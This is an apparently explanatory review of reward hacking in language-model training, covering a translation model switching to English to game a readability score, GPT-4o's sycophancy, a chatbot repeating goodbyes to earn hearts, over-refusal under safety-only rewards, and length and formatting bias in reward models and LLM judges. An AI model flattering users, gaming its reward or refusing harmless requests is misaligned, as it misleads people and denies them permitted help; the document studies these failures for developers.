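Other easy objectives can produce stranger results than short answers. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters each to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They summed two rewards with equal weight. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, scored accuracy, and jReadability, a formula for Japanese texts, scored readability.

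A tenth of the way through training with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct translated a test sentence about technology into Japanese and scored 0.33 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. A third of the way through, it produced a simplified English sentence instead. Readability rose to 0.99, and accuracy fell only to 0.57. The readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words, and an English sentence has none.

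The English sentence raised the total from 1.02 to 1.56, because readability rose by 0.66 while accuracy fell by 0.12. Accuracy would have needed more than 5.5 times the weight of readability to reverse the ranking. Much of the problem was the accuracy measure, which gave a sentence in the wrong language 0.57, not much less than a real translation.

The averages over the whole test set are less extreme. GRPO training raised Llama's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare answers) preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases. That figure was 68.8% for MO-GRPO, Ichihara and colleagues' alternative to GRPO, which rescales each reward by its own spread. But MO-GRPO's average total reward was 1.35, against 1.50 for GRPO. The translations that the judge preferred earned less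 reward, which means that GRPO was successfully optimising a sum that was a poor measure of translation quality.

Repairing the reward confirms this. When the team trained Llama to translate into Chinese, using a different readability measure, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. The team then added a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. With the same algorithm, the share fell to 1.2%, and the judge's preference for the trained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%.

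The other two models exploited the Japanese readability formula less severely. In one example, the Japanese model Sarashina translated a headline and then added a long English commentary, which raised its readability score. Training on both rewards lowered Sarashina's average accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62, whereas training on accuracy alone raised it to 0.70. The judge still preferred the model trained on both rewards to the original in 66% of cases, so some of the readability gain was probably real.

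Readability was easy to raise, but its scores also varied more than the accuracy scores throughout training. GRPO's advantage tends to follow the reward that varies most, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this variation from the effect of readability being easy to raise.

A length reward can also fall during training when it is combined with a conflicting reward. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model that tends to favour long answers with an explicit reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO raised the average reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36 even though it was measured exactly.

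### Approval from users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The model had become sycophantic, with responses that pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback in particular can favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

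This account fits the pattern of an easy objective, because a model can agree with a user without knowing anything more about the question, and agreement often earns a thumbs-up. The account also suggests that the new mix of rewards was wrong, since OpenAI had changed the mix and users in a small trial liked the result. But OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not say what the primary signal was or how it weighted each signal, and it reported no run without the feedback reward. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so we cannot tell from the incident how much any one of them contributed.

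Meta has published a controlled experiment with a similar reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a message with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with reward weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

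| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain of 28% amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Safety scores also fell, and the drop was similar at both weights. The tone became more cheerful, and the two versions trained for hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not ended the conversation.

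The reward model had learned this from its data. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Han and colleagues had made sure that the reward model's scores depended little on length, and average length changed by no more than 2%, but saying "bye" was still an easy way to raise the reward.

Lowering the weight worked better here than in the mathematics experiment. At a weight of 0.1, the goodbyes were more frequent than before but not repetitive, and most of the helpfulness remained. Two differences in the set-up may explain this. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so predicted hearts and helpfulness were not competing in the same response's score. The training method also picked the best of four responses instead of using GRPO's rescaled advantages.

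The reward for hearts was flawed because it gave credit for needless goodbyes. The fall in helpfulness is harder to judge. Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable with a fixed amount of training, because effort that goes into one reward is not available for the others. If they are right, longer training might have recovered part of the loss, but they did not test this.

### Refusal as the easy way to be safe

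Developers who reward a model for harmless answers face a similar problem, because a refusal is nearly always harmless. It is also short and formulaic, and cannot contain a factual mistake. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example from the training of a model that uses software tools. An LLM judge compared four responses to a harmless request and ranked the refusal second, above two answers that had not used the files available to the model. It did so even though its instructions favoured helpful answers in borderline cases.

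When the model turns down harmless requests, the problem is called over-refusal. Researchers have had dedicated tests for it since at least 2023, usually sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. It also occurs with a single learned reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes overly cautious and overly verbose answers among its examples of reward hacking.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts. The reward was 1 if a safety classifier judged the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The model was tested on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. Without visible reasoning, the share of refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, and the share of answers that a separate LLM judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%.

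Many of these refusals were appropriate, because 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts were harmful. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, which must include at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

GSPO, a relative of GRPO, optimized the reward it was given. Safety was the only objective, and a policy that refuses everything earns the maximum reward. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model learns to refuse everything when the reward omits helpfulness, but not what happens when helpfulness is included in the combined reward with too low a weight.

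The same team also tried a reward that scored helpfulness and capped the score of any refusal or unsafe response. Refusals fell to 5.3%, below the original rate. The LLM judge rated 86.5% of answers safe, while a second classifier rated 98.1% safe. These figures differ too much to show how much safety the model lost by refusing less often.

Another common defence is to mix harmless prompts into the training data and reward the model for helping with them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for the rest, and finds that this works better than a single preference score for all prompts. Refusing every prompt no longer earns the highest total reward, but the policy still has to learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

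Kim and Kumar (2026) used the same kind of mixture in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* but ran into a different problem. They wanted a model to explore harmful readings of a request in its reasoning and then answer safely, so that it would learn to recognise requests that only look dangerous. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for a safe answer and added a reward of up to 0.3 for harmful content in its reasoning. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

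When Kim and Kumar trained a model with GRPO and applied the total reward to the whole response, the safety of its answers levelled off early, but its reasoning kept becoming more harmful, well beyond what they considered necessary. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. This decline in helpfulness disappeared when they kept the same objective but credited the reasoning and the answer separately, so the objective itself was not the cause. The model trained on a single total had failed to learn which part of the response had earned which reward.

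## How a learned reward comes to pay for length

In chat training, even a single learned reward combines several qualities, because people who compare two answers weigh accuracy, clarity, tone and completeness but record only one preference. The data and the training procedure determine how much each quality counts toward the reward, and length can end up counting the most.

### From preferences to a weight on length

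Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, describe the reward model as a form of compression. It maps many qualities onto one number, so answers that differ in important ways can get the same score. This compression preserves length well because length is simple to represent. Conciseness is harder to preserve because it depends on how much detail the question called for.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, but only because it is usually more complete. A reward model that could detect completeness perfectly would give length no weight. If it could detect only length, it would fit the data best by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher, because σ(0.41) = 0.6. Real reward models fall somewhere in between, and the worse they are at detecting the quality that people responded to, the more they use length as a proxy for it.

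More labels of the same kind do not help separate annotators' bias from real quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that comparisons can show how much more one annotator favours a feature than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. If all annotators lean towards long answers, the labels look the same as they would if long answers were really better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, likewise point out that many different rewards fit the same preferences, however large the dataset.

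The policy then turns a slight lead into a strong incentive. If training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

A lead of 0.41 points therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 25,000 when β = 0.04. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the formula explains how a 60:40 split among raters can produce a policy that almost always writes long answers.

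### Three datasets and one small model

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from length. They used Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question sites, with upvotes as the preferences.
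- RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of synthetic chat responses. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, with prompts that steered one of them towards being unhelpful.

For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy that had already learned from example answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
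| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |

The correlations compare eight responses to the same prompt, so they do not merely reflect that some questions need longer answers than others.

WebGPT has the weakest preference for long answers in its data, but its reward model has the strongest correlation between reward and length. A correlation measures how closely reward follows length, not how much reward each extra token adds, so it is high when a reward model has learned little besides length. The WebGPT reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

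Singhal and colleagues also tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell the answers apart. Where the difference grew large, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had preferred the shorter one. The reward model thus picked up length as an easy feature, which then gave the policy an easy way to raise its reward.

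### How much of the gain was length

After PPO, the average reward was higher on all three datasets. To find out how much of this came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket:

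NRG = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (R_after,b − R_before,b)

Here n_b is the number of responses in bucket b from both models, N is the total number of responses, and the two R terms are the average rewards in the bucket after and before training.

In an invented example, 100 responses from before training and 100 from after are sorted into two buckets by length. Before training, 80 responses are short and score 1.0, and 20 are long and score 2.0, for an average of 1.2. After training, 20 are short and score 1.1, and 80 are long and score 2.1, for an average of 1.9. The average rose by 0.7 points, but the reward within each bucket rose by only 0.1, so the non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 points came from writing more long responses.

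In the real experiments, only 0.02 points of the 0.82-point reward gain on WebGPT, or 2%, came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure is uncertain because WebGPT answers grew so much longer during training that few from before and after fell into the same length bucket. The team repeated the analysis on policies trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers closer to their original length. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Answers on Stack started close to the maximum length and had little room to grow, which explains the high share there.

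### Training on length alone

The team then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content completely:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

This reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often simulated annotators preferred the result to the policy's answers before PPO, with the average length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
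|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No PPO, longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. Yet the simulated annotators did not always prefer the longer answer. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer answers than training on length did, but those answers won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler would have moved the policy far from the reference model, so the policy may have had to lengthen its answers with description instead.

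This supports an objection the paper itself raises, that longer answers may be better because they tell the reader more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work by Hu and colleagues, who found that LLM judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. If so, the non-length gain understates the real improvement, because it counts the benefit of any useful content in the extra tokens as an effect of length.

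The objection makes longer answers look less harmful, but it does not make the reward better. A reward that mostly tracks length gives padding nearly as high a score as useful detail, so whether the policy adds padding or detail depends on the KL penalty and the policy's earlier training.

The win rates came from simulated annotators, which were OpenAI models prompted to stand in for people, and Singhal and colleagues caution that these models may favour long answers. If they do, the same bias would have raised both policies' win rates. The experiment shows that this widely used test could hardly distinguish a learned reward from a length target, but not whether human readers could have.

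### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried to limit length at several points in the process. The next table shows the average length in tokens and the win rate against the standard PPO policy, where 50% means the two are equally good.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
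| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72, 44% |
| Long responses omitted | 127, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |
| Balanced preference data | no result given | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |

The stronger KL penalty used a β of 0.12 instead of 0.04. In the 60:40 example, this change cuts the factor in favour of the longer answer from about 25,000 to about 29, but it also weakens every other incentive in the reward. On WebGPT, it removed most of the growth in length and part of the gain in win rate. Even higher values of β prevented the policy from learning.

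The length penalty added (1 − len(y)/N) · σ to the reward, where N is the desired length and σ is the recent spread of the rewards. The team also tried omitting long responses by replacing them in each batch with other rollouts. Each of these two methods worked on only one dataset. In the other runs the reward did not rise, which the team reads as further evidence of how much PPO depended on length. Stricter constraints generally made convergence even harder.

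Balancing the data meant discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, people had preferred the longer and the shorter answer equally often. The three datasets responded very differently:

- On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. With length gone, it had learned almost nothing.
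- On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so equal numbers of long and short winners do not guarantee a neutral reward model.
- On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 while accuracy stayed at 61.9%. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than before PPO and still beat the standard one.

The Stack result is the most encouraging because it shows that a reward model can learn something other than length if the data contain it. Later methods correct the reward model more directly.

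A learned reward can also favor shorter responses. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, and PPO did not make the responses longer. This is to be expected when a short refusal can score well.

### Whether the result holds for newer models

In the 2023 experiments, about half the reward gain on Stack had nothing to do with length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from those experiments that length is most of what RLHF contributes when the goal is helpfulness. The conclusion is also doubtful for current systems, because *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent reward models penalise long answers.

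DatologyAI also says the evidence all comes from chat training. Wang and colleagues cite one finding from another setting, where reward models that score individual reasoning steps give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 finished assistants on 304 requests that need only a very short reply, such as the name of the largest planet, and counted the characters beyond a minimal answer. Among the 57 models with a known release date, excess length rose slightly with release date, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. The least wordy model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Modern training evidently does not always make models long-winded, but we cannot tell from a benchmark of finished models which stage of training caused the excess length.

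### Length growth without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score r(x, y) with

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response, multiplied by a constant, is called the implicit reward. Since DPO uses the same preference labels that would train a separate reward model, it can pick up the same preference for length.

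Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, demonstrated this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dataset of conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of summaries. After DPO, the policy's answers were about twice as long as either kind. Lower values of β produced longer answers, as the exponential formula predicts.

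The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference training data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own responses. A developer who checked for length bias only on the preference data would therefore have found little or none.

The increase also came early, with answers on the conversation data almost doubling in length within the first tenth of a pass through the dataset. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and distance from the reference model kept growing. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploits length, which the judge also rewards, and fails to learn subtler qualities. A variant with a length penalty improved more slowly but for longer, which fits their explanation.

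In the three settings of the 2023 experiments, DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did. With DPO, answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Ferrara and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. The 227 human annotators in their data preferred the longer answer about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. DPO lengthened the average answer by 96 tokens in a model with half a billion parameters and by 68 tokens in one with eight billion. The annotators favoured answers with Markdown formatting just as strongly, yet DPO did not measurably increase the share of formatted answers. Equally strong preferences in the labels can therefore have very different effects on the policy.

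DPO itself may be part of the explanation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation process is sensitive to length, independently of what annotators prefer. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms to the loss. The paper's corrected version of DPO shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

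DPO does not always make answers longer. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, standard DPO shortened one model's answers from 1,254 to 921 tokens and another's from 580 to 533, while both won far more comparisons than before. Models can also learn brevity directly from the preference data. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the preferred answers to multiple-choice questions followed a short template, and many rejected ones were long. Standard DPO cut responses from 28 words to 15, and because some of the long rejected answers were correct, the model also learned to leave out its reasons.

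## Testing a reward model or LLM judge for length bias

Before training, a developer can test a reward model or LLM judge for length bias by giving it pairs of answers that differ in length but not in quality. A common shortcut is to score a large sample of answers and measure the correlation between score and length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) did this with 4,000 outputs of a chat model and presented the strong correlation as evidence of length bias.

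A correlation between response length and score can't establish that a reward model has a length bias. Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model that responded only to completeness would also give them higher scores. A correlation can also hide a bias. Suppose the long answers in a sample deserve half a point more than the short ones on average, but the reward model deducts half a point for length. The average scores are then equal and the correlation is zero, despite the bias.

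Comparing only answers to the same prompt controls for differences between questions, but not for differences in quality between the answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression, which models the log-odds that a reward model prefers one of two texts as β₀ + β₁Δ, where Δ is the difference in tokens and β₀ is the log-odds at equal length. In its comparisons on utilitarianism, β₁ was between 0.07 and 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by two to four. But this regression doesn't control for quality either, so β₁ also includes the effects of quality and anything else that the longer texts have more of.

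### Building the pairs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) starts with 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. For each question, a language model wrote an answer and then a longer version that elaborated without adding facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the longer versions 178. An unbiased judge should call each of these padding pairs a tie.

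The test also needs pairs in which the longer answer is better, because a judge that calls everything a tie would otherwise look perfect. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length.

Rewriting does not always produce the intended pair. In 16 of Soumik's 50 padding pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so the developer has to count the tokens instead of relying on the labels. The added text may also be useful to a reader, so someone should read a sample of the pairs to check. It helps to choose questions for which a short answer is plainly enough. Borisov and colleagues measured excess length using 304 requests, each with a minimal sufficient answer that can serve as the short half of a pair.

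A rewrite can also change more than the developer asked for. In an example from *RATE* (2024), the attribute under test was whether a text began with a vowel. The original began with a vowel, contained typing errors and scored −7.6. The rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, but the rewriting model had also corrected the errors. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so the apparent two-point effect of the first letter came from correcting the typing errors.

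To test for length bias with the same method, the developer asks for a longer version of an answer, then a shorter version of that longer one, and compares the two rewrites. With this correction, *RATE* finds that apparent length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of simpler comparisons. Both rounds of rewriting cost only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also compares two rewrites that differ in length but not in content.

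The base answers should come from the policy the developer is about to train. In the DPO experiments by Park and colleagues, length bias was barely detectable on the preference data but strong on the policy's own responses. Some pairs should differ only modestly in length, as rollouts for the same prompt do early in training, because adding one sentence may affect the reward differently than tripling the answer's length.

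### Swapping the order

An LLM judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. If the longer answer always comes first, this position bias looks like length bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the first answer. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across runs.

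The remedy is to ask the judge about every pair twice, once in each order. Soumik describes keeping a verdict if both orders agree and recording a tie otherwise. Reward models normally score each answer separately, so they do not need this step.

The tie rule works well for measuring bias but can make ordinary judging less accurate. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, the rule turned many correct verdicts into ties and lowered the agreement of Soumik's five judges with the correct labels by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

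The analysis can also easily confuse position with length, as an earlier version of Soumik's did. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padding pairs. The paper's summary of its claims still lists all five judges as preferring the shorter answer, but its result tables, which use the actual lengths, show that three of them chose the longer answer more often.

### The signed bias score

The signed bias score for the padding pairs is

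b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

The score is +1 for a judge that always picks the longer answer, −1 for one that always picks the shorter, and 0 if the two preferences balance. Random inconsistency cancels out on average because it favours longer and shorter answers equally often.

Suppose a judge sees 50 padding pairs in both orders. After the tie rule, it prefers the longer answer in 25 pairs and the shorter in 10, with 15 ties. The score is 25/50 − 10/50 = 0.30. Counting each pair as +1, −1 or 0, the standard error is

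√((0.50 + 0.20 − 0.30²) / 50) = 0.11

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.11, or about 0.08 to 0.52. The judge very probably favours longer answers, but the test leaves open whether the bias is slight or severe. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

The calculation needs to include ties. If they are left out, the judge prefers the longer answer in 25 of 35 pairs, or 71%. A judge with 5 verdicts for the longer answer, 2 for the shorter and 43 ties would also reach 71%, although its bias score is only 0.06.

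The developer then measures accuracy on the pairs in which the longer answer is more complete. Ideally, accuracy is high on these pairs and the bias score is near zero on the padding pairs. If the bias score is strongly positive, high accuracy proves little, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get all of these pairs right. For a developer who wants thorough answers, a negative bias score with low accuracy is most worrying, because the judge tends to choose short answers even when they are incomplete.

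The signed score can exaggerate a reward model's length bias. A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so one that adds 0.01 points for any padding gets a bias score of +1. The developer should therefore also report the average score difference between the long and short versions, and compare it with the average difference between a complete answer and a truncated one. If padding adds 0.3 points and completeness adds 1.5, the policy gains a fifth as much from padding as from including the missing content. However, GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a difference of 0.01 can matter when the rollouts are otherwise equally good.

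### When padding changes a verdict

A judge may favour padding when two answers are otherwise equal and still choose correctly when one is better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, test whether padding causes mistakes by using pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They pad the worse answer in one version and the better answer in the other. A judge that rewards padding makes new mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that penalises padding makes them when the better one is. CALM, the benchmark they build on, pads only the worse answer, so a judge that strongly penalises length would look robust or even unusually accurate.

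Some verdicts change because the judge is inconsistent. To allow for this, Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after padding. If padding changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 8 percentage points. They call the excess a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points. The choice of threshold is a judgement call, but having one keeps developers from acting on statistically significant differences that are too small to matter.

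### Verbosity bias in LLM judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that LLMs judging chat assistants can favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own outputs. Saito and colleagues found the same year that LLM judges favoured long answers more than people did. Borisov and colleagues summarise later work by Chiang and Lee, in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

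Soumik's results show how much judges differ. The bias scores in the table use a simple prompt that asks for a verdict with reasons.

| Judge | Bias on padding pairs | Accuracy when the longer answer was more complete | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
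| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs and few ties, the margin of error on a padding score is as large as 0.28. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly above zero, but Claude's slight preference for shorter answers and Flash's for longer ones could both be due to chance.

The judge's prompt also affects length bias. Soumik tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on five criteria, with the answers shown in both orders. GPT-4o's bias score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The same change raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, from 58% to 69.5%. A judge can become more accurate overall while also favouring padding more, so measuring agreement with people cannot replace the paired test. The developer has to run that test with the exact prompt that training will use.

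Soumik ran these experiments in 2025. Norman and colleagues included models released up to March 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and report a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity bias no longer needs to be a main focus when checking judges, at least under standard pairwise instructions. But they measure it as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between MT-Bench answers, which also differ in quality. On this measure, the two judges with the strongest bias in Soumik's paired test, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score only 0.001 and 0.003. The figures are also suspiciously uniform, since chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 with 2,391 comparisons. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as proof that the problem is solved.

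Newer judges seem to penalize padding rather than reward it. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 500 mathematics and science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. When the researchers padded the clearer answer, all five judges switched to the other one often enough to count as biased, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge in the same test, rewarded padding.

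This reaction may be partly justified, because padding can make an answer less clear, and that answer was better because it was clearer. The judges may also have reacted to GPT-4 Turbo's style of filler, since it wrote the padding. Still, a developer who trains against one of these judges should watch for answers that become too short as well as too long.

At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, running the paired test on 75 pairs in both orders would cost between 5 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1.09 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

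### Formatting bias

A longer answer often has more headings, bullet points and bold text, and a judge may react to these instead of the length. Soumik tested formatting separately with 50 pairs of answers, each with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, presenting each pair in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, and the formatting bias was larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama.

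Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so this preference is not necessarily a fault. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs to check. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. The human rate is uncertain because there were only two readers, who agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the Gemini models would still be well above a considerably higher human rate. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing.

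In a length test, both answers should have the same formatting, or none. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks in each response. A tester can use the same counts to find pairs of original and padded answers that differ in more than length.

### Overcorrection in reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can become much longer and still be correct. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. A language model then rewrote the correct solution verbosely, to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

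| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, an older model from 2023, could not tell right from wrong when the two solutions were about equally long. It scored 83.7% on verbose correct solutions because it favoured length, and it would presumably have favoured verbose wrong solutions just as readily. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but their scores fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when those solutions were verbose. A policy trained against the AllenAI model could therefore earn a higher reward for a concise wrong solution than for a verbose correct one.

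The developers of the newer models had selected their preference data to remove the bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same reward model trained with and without this selection. The verbose solutions may also have been worse in other ways, since the model that rewrote them was fairly small and was told to add explanation and context whether or not they helped.

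On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, score correlated positively with length for all five models, at 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. The AllenAI model was biased against verbose correct solutions even though its correlation was 0.37. A developer who read that correlation as a preference for long answers and added a length penalty would have made the bias worse.

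Comparing answers to the same question gives a different result. Among 64 ordinary responses to each mathematics problem, the correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models. These models may penalize only lengths that ordinary responses rarely reach, or differences in quality may have cancelled out the penalty. Testing padding pairs with a range of length differences would help distinguish these explanations.

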